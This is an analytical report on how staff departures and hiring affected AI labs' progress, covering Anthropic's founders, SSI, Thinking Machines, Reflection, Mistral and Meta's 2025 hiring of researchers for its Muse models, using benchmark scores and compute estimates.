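So the departures probably did little to slow OpenAI's improvement, but they did much more to weaken its position in the market. Anthropic had the largest stock market listing on record in November 2026, about five years after its founders left OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It sells to many of the same customers as OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept those fifteen people, it might have had the market for AI programming tools largely to itself for longer.

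Both readings of the case can therefore be right, since they are about different losses. The first is that OpenAI hardly missed the people, and the second is that their departure hurt it later, when their new company caught up. In the two years after they left, the first reading would have seemed complete.

There are still two reasons to give the second reading somewhat less weight. Google had the money, chips and researchers to catch up with OpenAI whether or not Anthropic existed, and by 2024 its models were close. And if Amodei's group had stayed at OpenAI, they would have been working under leaders they disagreed with, so some of them would probably have left later or spent their time arguing.

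The departure of Anthropic's founders provides very little evidence about the effects of a mass exit like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023. OpenAI could replace the tenth of its staff who left because the rest stayed and could train new hires. By January 2023 it had about 375 employees, more than twice as many as when the group left.

### Know-how, money or published research?

Published research would nearly have been enough for the first stage, building a model as good as GPT-3. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released a model with 178 billion weights in August 2021, before Anthropic had published anything about a model of its own. Meta released a close copy of GPT-3 in May 2022, along with a logbook of the many crashes and restarts during training. Neither company had hired GPT-3's makers. Anthropic also used public data. About an eighth of the text for its first large model came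 from smaller collections, most of them taken from The Pile, a free data set that volunteers had put online around the turn of 2021.

Money wasn't a serious obstacle at this stage either. Most outside estimates of GPT-3's training cost fall between $5 million and $12 million, so $124 million would have paid for at least ten such runs. The founders' experience probably saved them some months and some failed runs, but others got to roughly the same place without it.

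Some of what the founders brought from OpenAI was also wrong. According to the scaling laws of 2020, a lab with more compute should use most of it for a larger model and only a little for more text. In March 2022 DeepMind showed that labs should increase model size and text about equally, which works out to about 20 tokens of text per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight. Anthropic's 52-billion-weight model was trained on almost eight, so Anthropic had already moved some way in the right direction, but it learned the better rule from DeepMind's paper, as other labs did.

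Money then became the limit. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, which would have used up nearly all of Anthropic's first funding round. In the spring of 2023, Anthropic told investors that its next frontier model would require spending about $1 billion over 18 months. That autumn, Amazon promised up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion, and Claude 3 Opus came out the following March. This order of events suggests that the founders might have caught up much sooner with the same money a year earlier, though they would also have had to find the chips.

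Yet several companies with more money hadn't caught up with OpenAI by March 2024. Amazon had far more computing capacity than Anthropic, which became its customer, and was training its own language models. It still invested billions in Anthropic, a company of a few hundred people, and its own models weren't competitive with GPT-4 that March. Meta didn't match GPT-4 until July. Hobart thinks that Anthropic made one big bet from the start, on the scaling laws, and kept to it. That choice of research direction may have been the most valuable thing the founders brought with them.

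The founders raised this money partly because of who they were. An unknown team with the same plan would hardly have raised $704 million in 15 months without a product. Two of the investors, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, were known for their interest in the risks of advanced AI, so the founders' reputation for taking safety seriously probably helped as much as their work on GPT-3. A team that left to build products faster would have had to look for different investors.

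Many more people than the original fifteen built Claude 3. Anthropic had about 160 employees in the summer of 2023, and the original group made up at most a tenth of them. By then, the ability to recruit may have mattered as much as anything the founders remembered from OpenAI. Published research seems to explain most of the first year's progress. Money mostly determined when Anthropic could catch up, while know-how, direction and recruiting explain why Anthropic, rather than one of a dozen richer companies, could make use of the money.

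One case can't settle how much of a lab's capability leaves with its staff, and Anthropic's founders also had favourable conditions for catching up. They had worked together for years, and in the study of stock analysts, those who moved in such groups lost least. They left when a competitive model still cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI had published most of its methods up to that point. A group leaving a frontier lab today would find much less published about its rivals' methods and would pay far more for its first serious model.

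### The founders in the 2026 filing

The group has also stayed together. According to The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026), seven former OpenAI employees still lead Anthropic, almost six years after most of them left OpenAI.

Anthropic's prospectus makes the company's dependence on its founders unusually formal. A single share, which carries no right to profits, gives the seven founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. That majority doesn't depend on how much stock any of them keeps, whereas an ordinary founder loses votes by selling stock.

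The filing also lists Dario Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business. It was one of five risks that stood out to Fortune's reporter, Nolan, in the 94 pages of risk factors. Anthropic also acknowledges in that section that people "within our organization" worry about catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The founders left OpenAI over a disagreement about safety, and their own staff could one day leave Anthropic for the same reason.

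Mowshowitz titles the staff section of his commentary "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", after the slogan OpenAI's employees posted during the November 2023 crisis. He expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and the independent trust that elects most of the board to take over once enough of them have gone. If he is right, a threat to resign would give Anthropic's founders less leverage than it gave Altman's supporters. They would take their knowledge and ability to recruit with them, but leave the trust in control of the company.

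## How far have the labs founded in 2024 and 2025 got?

None of the best-known labs founded by people who left OpenAI and Google in 2024 and 2025 has yet released a model that matches the best one available that month. Within a year, some of these founders had more than ten times the $124 million that Anthropic's founders raised in their first round. They could also study free open-weight models that were only months behind the leading ones.

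### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, half a year after he voted to dismiss Sam Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026). The lab has one stated goal, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Sutskever said at the start that he wouldn't build products along the way, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

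Investors gave SSI $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025, at $32 billion. Alphabet and Nvidia both took part that spring, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. In July 2026 Nvidia invested again. Neither company gave the sum, but press reports put it at $5 billion, which would bring the total to about $8 billion. (Other totals are in circulation. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by a forecasting company, found figures from $3 billion to a fabricated $14.1 billion.)

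SSI has never said how much compute it has. It relied mainly on TPUs, Google's AI chips, until the Nvidia deal, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026). SSI expects that deal to multiply its compute by ten within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," the company wrote, as quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). If one investment can buy a tenfold increase, SSI's cluster was probably small compared with those of OpenAI or Anthropic.

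Gross is the only founder to have left. Meta tried to buy SSI in June 2025 and, when Sutskever refused, hired Gross instead. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president. The lab has about 50 employees, and FutureSearch could identify only two of them as former senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. So SSI is much more like a star who moves alone than a team that moves together, and the stock analysts in Groysberg's study did worse when they moved alone.

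By October 2026, 28 months after its founding, SSI had published no model, product or paper, and FutureSearch gave it an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything before the end of the year. A model launch had seemed close for a few weeks in August. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in the lab, said on a podcast that it would come that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, wrote that he had just got access to the year's most important new model, though he didn't name it, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported claims that SSI's model could keep updating its weights as it read.

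SSI is doing what it said it would do, so this record doesn't show that it has failed, but it doesn't show that it has succeeded either. The best outside evidence of success is that Nvidia invested after what NVIDIA (2026) called "rare access" to the research. However, Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will buy, and Globes expects the investment to return to Nvidia through those purchases. Globes also reports that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

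### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with five other former OpenAI employees. Barret Zoph had led OpenAI's post-training research, and Luke Metz had worked on it. Lilian Weng had run safety research, and John Schulman had co-founded the company. Andrew Tulloch had also worked there, though he had spent most of his career at Meta.

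In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion, the largest seed round Silicon Valley had seen, according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). In October it released its first product, Tinker, which customers use to fine-tune open-weight models, or train them further for a particular job.

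Thinking Machines released its first model of its own, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, 17 months after the company's founding. Inkling has 975 billion weights, of which it uses 41 billion at a time, and anyone can download it. The company trained it from scratch, but the design draws on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and the post-training used data generated by Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫, 2026) attributes the information about both Chinese models to the company.

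Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling six days after OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 in June. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges in *Inkling* (2026) that its model is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Inkling scored 41 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and ranked thirteenth of roughly a hundred models, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. The top score was about 20 points higher.

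Inkling did better on a leaderboard the company chose to show, where people compare web apps without knowing which model built them. It scored 1257, against 1260 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1333 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula, people would prefer the leader's app to Inkling's about 61% of the time. The gap between Inkling and the best models depends a good deal on the task, but the broader index is the fairer measure of whether a lab has caught up.

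### Why four co-founders left

Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had rehired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Reports that two more researchers were leaving followed within two days. Weng left in July, which meant that four of the six co-founders had gone in about a year and only Murati and Schulman remained.

Of the four, only Weng's reasons are on record in her own words. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve AI. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher at a large lab doesn't have to raise money or run a company.

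Zoph's case is in dispute. Murati told her staff that the company had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that OpenAI did not share the concerns. By her account, Zoph told Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and Murati fired him that Wednesday. Simo also said that the hiring had been in the works for several weeks. Both sides agree that Murati fired him, but Kahn and Goldman describe no evidence for the alleged conduct, which would explain only one of the four departures even if it occurred.

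Money is the best-sourced explanation for the rest of the January group, though the source is anonymous. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that people "are being offered insane packages to return to OpenAI". The same person mentioned frustration over an unclear product plan, but said the company had since resolved it.

A coming share sale is a plausible reason to leave, but nobody has documented it for any of these people. OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about listing their shares within a year or two, so their employees could expect to turn equity into cash long before anyone at Thinking Machines. Scarce compute is the weakest explanation. Kahn and Goldman rightly suggest that new labs may struggle to get enough chips for research, but they quote no one who left for that reason.

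The former researcher also suspected that OpenAI wanted to spoil Murati's next fundraising round, because investors dislike seeing founders leave. If that was the plan, it didn't entirely work. Nvidia later made what it called a "significant investment" in her company and agreed to supply enough of its next chips to draw at least a gigawatt of power, about the output of a nuclear reactor. OpenAI also lost Zoph again about five months after he came back, Axios reported.

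Thinking Machines still released Inkling half a year after losing its chief technology officer. That suggests the remaining staff could finish the work, although Zoph and Metz may well have made the main decisions before they left. The departures probably hurt recruiting more. A young lab has hardly any users, brand or revenue to keep people, so its founders' reputations are a large part of what it can offer a new researcher.

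### Other new labs

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in March 2024 to build coding agents. The company turned to large open-weight models in 2025. Liam Fedus, who had led post-training at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk of Google DeepMind founded Periodic Labs in 2025 to combine AI with automated laboratories that make and test new materials.

Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, is a slightly earlier example of how fast a new lab could move. Its three founders came from DeepMind and from the Meta group that built the first Llama model. The company released a small open-weight model after five months and a large commercial one after ten.

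| Lab | Founded | Money raised | First large model | Months from founding | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | None released | – | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 | Thirteenth on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0, October 2026 | 31 | 30 points on a revised version of that index; fifth place had 54 |
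| Periodic Labs | 2025 | $300 million seed round | Aims at materials science instead | – | – |
| Mistral | April 2023 | About €490 million by the end of 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024 | 10 | Second to GPT-4 among models on sale to developers, by its own tests |

FutureSearch puts Inkling at about 25 on the revised index, so Beam, which came three months later, is somewhat better. Reflection also spent much of its 31 months on a different product. It took about a year to produce Beam after changing its plan.

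Timing had a lot to do with how quickly Mistral approached the frontier. When it released Mistral Large, GPT-4 was nearly a year old and only OpenAI had a clearly better model. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a week later, and Mistral has not been as close to the top since. Mistral was matching a standard that had barely changed for a year, while the labs founded in 2024 and 2025 are chasing several companies that release better models every few months.

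Such departures continue. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left his post as Google DeepMind's chief scientist to found a company with three senior colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The company, Discovery Loop, plans to automate scientific research, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*.

### Would more chips have been enough?

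A lack of compute is the obvious explanation for the new labs' position, and their founders seem to agree. Levy said of the Nvidia deal, in a comment quoted by Dina, that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer". SSI had a small team for two years before it could afford a big computer. Thinking Machines won't start to get its gigawatt of compute until early 2027. Reflection rents its chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. At that rate, the $4.6 billion it has raised would last about two and a half years, even if it paid no salaries.

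FutureSearch expects the gap to persist. Its highest central forecast for any of these labs is 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, for Thinking Machines, while OpenAI is building towards 10 gigawatts.

Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, with 41 billion weights active for each token. At six operations per active weight per token, that comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of what outsiders estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. DeepSeek has said that the final training of V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, cost about $5.6 million in chip rental. Inkling's training took 3.4 times as much computation, so at DeepSeek's prices it would have cost about $19 million.

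The true cost was surely higher, because DeepSeek trains unusually cheaply and the estimate leaves out experiments and most of the post-training. But $19 million is about 1% of the seed round, so even if the run cost five times as much, the company could have paid for a much larger one. Perhaps it didn't because it couldn't get enough chips in one place, or had used most of its compute on experiments. It may also have wanted a model that customers could afford to run and adapt, which is how it describes Inkling.

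The comparison with Chinese labs also casts doubt on the compute explanation. 董 reports in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* that Inkling scored below some leading Chinese models on Thinking Machines' own tests. On the web-app leaderboard it ranked behind GLM 5.2 from Zhipu AI, which spends far less on compute than Anthropic. A chip shortage can explain why Thinking Machines trails Anthropic, but it doesn't explain well why the company trails Zhipu.

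Zhipu has had more time, however. It was training language models years before Thinking Machines existed.

### Are they simply young?

Anthropic first took the lead 38 months after its founding. On the same schedule, SSI would take the lead in August 2027 and Thinking Machines in April 2028. At 17 months, Anthropic was just finishing the first Claude and was about a generation behind OpenAI. Thinking Machines released Inkling at the same age, and it was also well behind the leading models. By that comparison, Thinking Machines is roughly on Anthropic's schedule.

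The newer labs seem unlikely to keep to the rest of Anthropic's schedule. Thinking Machines lost most of its founders before it had a second model, whereas all seven of Anthropic's stayed. Anthropic also had essentially one company to catch, while FutureSearch says that even Google, Meta and xAI now struggle to keep up with the two leaders. FutureSearch's central forecasts for a frontier model are April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines, each about seven years or more after the lab was founded.

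Those dates are very uncertain, with SSI's ranging from November 2027 to July 2039. They also rest on few observations. Reflection and Thinking Machines have each released one large model and SSI has released none, but it takes at least two to see whether a lab is gaining on its rivals.

xAI is the best evidence that a new lab with enough chips needn't wait that long. It built one of the largest clusters in the world and reached first place on Chatbot Arena less than two years after its founding in 2023.

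### Labs with another goal

Some of these labs aren't trying to top a leaderboard. Periodic Labs would count a better superconductor as success, which a general capability index wouldn't measure. According to 机器之心, Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In his view, today's models generalise much worse than people do, and more data and compute alone won't fix that. If he believes this, SSI had no reason to spend its first $3 billion replicating GPT-5.

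A lab can also use a different goal to excuse a low score. Thinking Machines presents Inkling as a good base for customers to adapt, and says it was aiming for a balance of cost and performance. But 箫, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that Murati hopes customisable models will help to narrow the gap with OpenAI and its peers, and the Nvidia agreement refers to training frontier models, so Thinking Machines seems to want frontier performance as well. Reflection's stated aim is to build frontier models with open weights, so it can't attribute a low score to a different goal.

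Even SSI's position has shifted a little. Sutskever has since said that his direct route to superintelligence would still involve releasing it gradually, and FutureSearch gives SSI a 58% chance of releasing something publicly by the end of 2028. SSI has also bought ten times the compute, so its next phase will look more like that of other labs, with large, expensive runs that can visibly fail.

### Did the know-how travel?

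At least some of what these researchers knew was useful outside their old labs, without the old code and colleagues. A group of former OpenAI staff trained a model of nearly a trillion weights from scratch in under a year and a half, which they could hardly have done if their skills had been useful only at OpenAI. xAI also drew its first researchers from several companies, so they had no old team to bring with them.

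Inkling follows a published design and learned partly from another lab's model, so it is weak evidence of how much its makers remembered of OpenAI's unpublished methods. Some of that knowledge was probably out of date by the time they had the chips to use it. They weren't free to use some of it, and a design that everyone can trace to DeepSeek is at least easy to defend in court. Whatever they remembered doesn't seem to have given them much of a lead over Chinese labs that had never employed anyone from OpenAI's core team.

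The departures also fit the weaker version. Three of the four co-founders who left Thinking Machines returned, or reportedly returned, to OpenAI, where their experience would be worth most if it depended on OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI also offered more money, more compute and shares that would soon be easy to sell, so returning would have made sense even if their skills worked equally well anywhere.

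Compute and time seem to explain most of the gap between these labs and the leaders, and SSI's choice of goal seems to explain most of its silence. Thinking Machines will provide a better test in 2027, when it will have a gigawatt of new chips and two years of practice with its own training stack. If its next large model is still far behind, lack of compute will be a much less convincing explanation, and it will be more plausible that losing its founders held the lab back.

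## What did Meta's 2025 hiring buy, and how fast?

The labs founded in 2024 and 2025 had experienced people but had to rent or build almost everything else. Meta had the opposite problem in the spring of 2025. It owned some of the world's largest clusters of AI chips, had made $62 billion in profit in 2024, and could put a new model in front of more than three billion users. It also had the code and data from three generations of Llama models. But the fourth generation, released that April, was widely considered a disappointment.

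Meta then hired new researchers. This case comes closest to showing what people add to a company that already has everything else, although Meta's spending on chips was also growing quickly.

### Llama 4 and the missing authors

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and postponed a much larger one, Behemoth. Critics panned the release, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that it had run some of its published benchmarks on special versions it never released to the public. One of these came second on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, while the version anyone could download came about thirtieth.

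By May 2025, Meta had lost 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, published in February 2023. Five were at Mistral, which two of them had co-founded, and others had gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere.

Given their dates, these departures don't explain Llama 4's problems very well. Mistral's founders left in the spring of 2023, and more than a year later Meta released Llama 3.1, which did about as well as the original GPT-4. Hundreds of people who had nothing to do with the first Llama paper built it, so Meta could replace the authors for at least one generation. Press accounts also blame Llama 4's problems on haste after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and on friction between Meta's research and product groups.

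### More than fifty hires

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels training data, and made Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The arrangement resembled other companies' licence-and-hire deals, except that Meta bought shares. Wang had never trained a frontier model, but Scale had sold data to OpenAI and Google as well as Meta, so he and the colleagues he brought probably had a good idea of what data the leading labs were buying.

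On 30 June Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a new unit under Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named 11 researchers who were joining it. Seven came straight from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and soon became the unit's chief scientist, and Trapit Bansal and Hongyu Ren, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Meta paused hiring for the unit in the second half of August. By then it had hired more than 50 people, according to The Wall Street Journal. More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic.

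Much less is certain about their pay. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said offers that large were for a few leadership posts and were not simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office, publicly denied that they had received $100 million to sign.

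Beyond that, there are only reports from unnamed sources. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly got a package of about $250 million over four years, and Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's language-model team, reportedly got one of more than $200 million. The largest reported offer, of up to $1.5 billion, went to Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines. Meta called that account "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned down Meta's first approach but joined a few months later.

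Even at the rumoured pay, the hires cost Meta far less than its chips. If all 50 got $100 million over four years, which is surely too much for most of them, Meta would pay them $1.25 billion a year. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) puts Meta's capital spending at $72.22 billion in 2025 and its plans for 2026 at $115 billion to $135 billion. The hires would have been worth their pay if they had made that spending 2% more useful. The Scale deal cost more, a fifth of the 2025 figure, but it got Meta half of the company as well as Wang.

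Some of the new hires didn't stay. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight went back to OpenAI within about a month. Rishabh Agarwal, who had come from Google DeepMind that spring, left in August after five months. Zhao reportedly threatened to return to OpenAI, and signed the paperwork to do so, before Meta gave him the title of chief scientist.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after Zuckerberg's announcement. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) describes a rebuild of the company's pretraining stack over those nine months. Meta called the model "small and fast by design" because it planned to test the new methods on a modest model before training larger ones. The Next Web reported that Muse Spark, Meta's first reasoning model, was late because it had fallen short of its rivals in earlier internal tests.

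Artificial Analysis tested Muse Spark before launch and placed it fourth, with a score of 52. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shared the top score of 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 53. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 when it came out, and concludes that Meta had essentially closed the gap to the frontier in a single release.

Three more versions followed in the next five months. Their scores can't be plotted on one graph with the first version's, because Artificial Analysis kept replacing tests that had become too easy. Its *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) shows that the original Muse Spark's score had dropped from 52 to 43 by July, although the model hadn't changed. Meta can still be compared with other labs on a given day.

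| Date in 2026 | Meta's best-placed model | Its score | Top score that day | Companies ahead of Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 52 | 57 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 62 | 66 | Anthropic |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | Anthropic |
| 27 October | Muse Wonder Full | At most 50 | 58 | Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google |

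Meta was at its strongest in early September, when the public version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61, level with the best models from OpenAI and xAI. It also cost less to run than any other model scoring 59 or more. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) is subtitled "Meta reaches the frontier". On that month's tests, Meta had gained eight points since July's version 1.1. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also scored 61 and was about equal to Muse Spark 1.3 as a coding agent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

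That was 14 months after Zuckerberg's announcement. Meta released its larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the company's overhaul to 14 months before that release, which would be August 2025, though in April Meta had dated the rebuild to July. Counting from 30 June 2025, Muse Wonder took 15 and a half months.

Published scores for Muse Wonder vary by source and date. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported a launch score of 56 for the Full model, three points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Four weeks later, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Muse Wonder 44. The scores differ partly because they are for two different models, and partly because Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index on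 27 October. On the new version, Opus 5.5 still scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but the best model from any company other than Anthropic and OpenAI was a Gemini with 50. Muse Wonder Full was among the models tested, so it scored at most 50.

Changes to the index may explain why Meta's score fell by at least six points while OpenAI's rose by four. Tests with private questions or answers, which a lab can't train for directly, now make up 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) had begun to shift weight towards such tests in September "to prevent gaming", and after what happened with Llama 4, some readers will suspect that Meta's earlier scores on public tests overstated its models' abilities. A more ordinary explanation is that the new index gives more weight to scientific work, where GPT-6 Astra is especially strong. Meta found that Muse Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar tasks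 than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted, but it compared the model only with its predecessor, so the finding doesn't show how it ranks against rivals.

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked them first and second in its Intelligence Index, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Opus 5.5 with 59 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). No Meta model was close, though only Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had models among those offering the most capability for a given price. After the hiring, Meta quickly returned to the leading group and could claim second place among the companies for about six weeks.

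### Less than a tenth of the compute

Meta's most striking figure is about training costs. It says its new methods can reach the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. To work this out, its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a curve to the results, and read off how much compute the new recipe would need to reach a given level of performance. They credit changes to the model's design, to the procedure that adjusts its weights, and to the choice of training data. (The Next Web attributes the saving to "thought compression", a penalty for reasoning at length. That makes answers cheaper, but Meta's comparison is about pretraining.)

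Meta reports that Maverick uses 17 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. A tenth of that total is less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

The tenfold saving is a large gain, but any competent lab would have achieved some of it. Dario Amodei estimated that better methods cut the cost of a given capability fourfold each year, and at that rate a tenfold saving takes about 20 months. Meta did it in the 12 months between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, so it made about eight months more progress than the average lab would have in that time. But Maverick was a weak starting point. If Meta's methods were already eight months behind other labs' in April 2025, which seems plausible, the new team only caught up.

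Meta also says its recipe is much more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison". This claim got less attention but, if true, would be better evidence that the hires brought something others didn't have. The models compared must be mostly open-weight, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let outsiders examine their best models straight after pretraining. Beating them would suggest that Meta had gone beyond published methods, and 20 people from OpenAI would probably know some unpublished ones. But this too is Meta's own comparison, and *Life After Llama* notes that the company disclosed neither the size and design of Muse Spark nor its training data and methods. Outsiders can't tell whether a given improvement came from OpenAI, a published paper or new work at Meta.

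The small test models are a further reason for caution, since the saving may be different on a large model.

The know-how that Meta's hires brought seems most likely to have helped in post-training. Much of the jump from 18 to 52 comes from comparing a model that answers at once with one that reasons first. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked in September 2024 and DeepSeek had published a recipe in January 2025, yet Meta had no reasoning model when it released Llama 4. A year later Meta had a competitive one and reported "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, which is notoriously unstable at large scale. Bansal, Ren and others had done this work before and probably knew much that the published recipe left out.

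### What else had changed at Meta?

More compute could also explain Meta's progress, though it explains Muse Wonder better than Muse Spark. Meta trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt, so extra chips may account for much of its improvement over Muse Spark. They account less easily for Muse Spark, which Meta deliberately kept small, although more chips would have let the team run more experiments. Llama 4 also hadn't failed for lack of chips. Zuckerberg had boasted in late 2024 that Meta was training it on a cluster of more than 100,000.

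Published research is a stronger rival explanation for Meta's progress, because other companies reached about the same level without a hiring spree. On 17 July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, scored 57 against 51 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). On 2 September, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 60, one point below the public version of Muse Spark 1.3. Both companies had much smaller budgets than Meta, and neither had hired 20 people from OpenAI.

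In the October index, Meta was ahead of only some of these labs. GLM-5.3 dropped to 32, well below Muse Wonder's 44, but Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. American labs have also accused Chinese ones of training on American models' answers, which is another way to acquire know-how without hiring anyone. Still, a well-run company with Meta's resources could probably have reached roughly Muse Spark's level from the open literature.

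Meta reorganised its AI work more than once. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI groups but spared the team of new hires. Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, left soon afterwards to found a company. In March 2026 Meta created a second AI engineering unit outside Wang's control, which Kahn says many people saw as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, describes staff who felt whiplashed, and engineers whom Meta had moved to data collection, which some of them found mind-numbing. This much upheaval is unlikely to have helped in the short run. But giving a single team clear authority over the next model may have helped a lot, and that effect is nearly impossible to separate from the effect of the hiring, because Meta gave the authority to the new hires.

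The new team spent nine months replacing much of what Meta already had rather than using its existing training stack. At the launch, Wang described "New infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines", as quoted by The Next Web. OpenAI had also rebuilt its stack before GPT-4. A company keeps its training stack when staff leave, but if new teams typically choose to rebuild it, the code is worth less than it appears. The new researchers mainly needed Meta's chips, money and users.

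The new hires also needed Meta's existing staff. After the October cuts the unit still had just under 3,000 people, so the 50 hires made up less than 2% of it. Meta says Muse Wonder brought together "the work of teams across Meta", and that must be true, because a few dozen newcomers couldn't have kept a gigawatt data centre busy by themselves. Meta's engineers had created PyTorch and had been running enormous clusters for years.

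Thinking Machines released Inkling a few days after Muse Spark 1.1, and it scored 41, ten points less. People who had helped to build OpenAI's models worked on both. Thinking Machines had been going for about five months longer, but it had far fewer chips and no large engineering staff. So former OpenAI researchers did much better with Meta's resources than without them, and Meta did much better with their help than it had with Llama 4. The hires most likely supplied direction, and experience in training reasoning models, to a company that could act on both immediately. It is uncertain how many months they saved. Going from scratch to fourth place in nine months is fast for this field, but Moonshot and Zhipu were moving just as fast, so it is hard to credit the hires with saving more than perhaps six months to a year.

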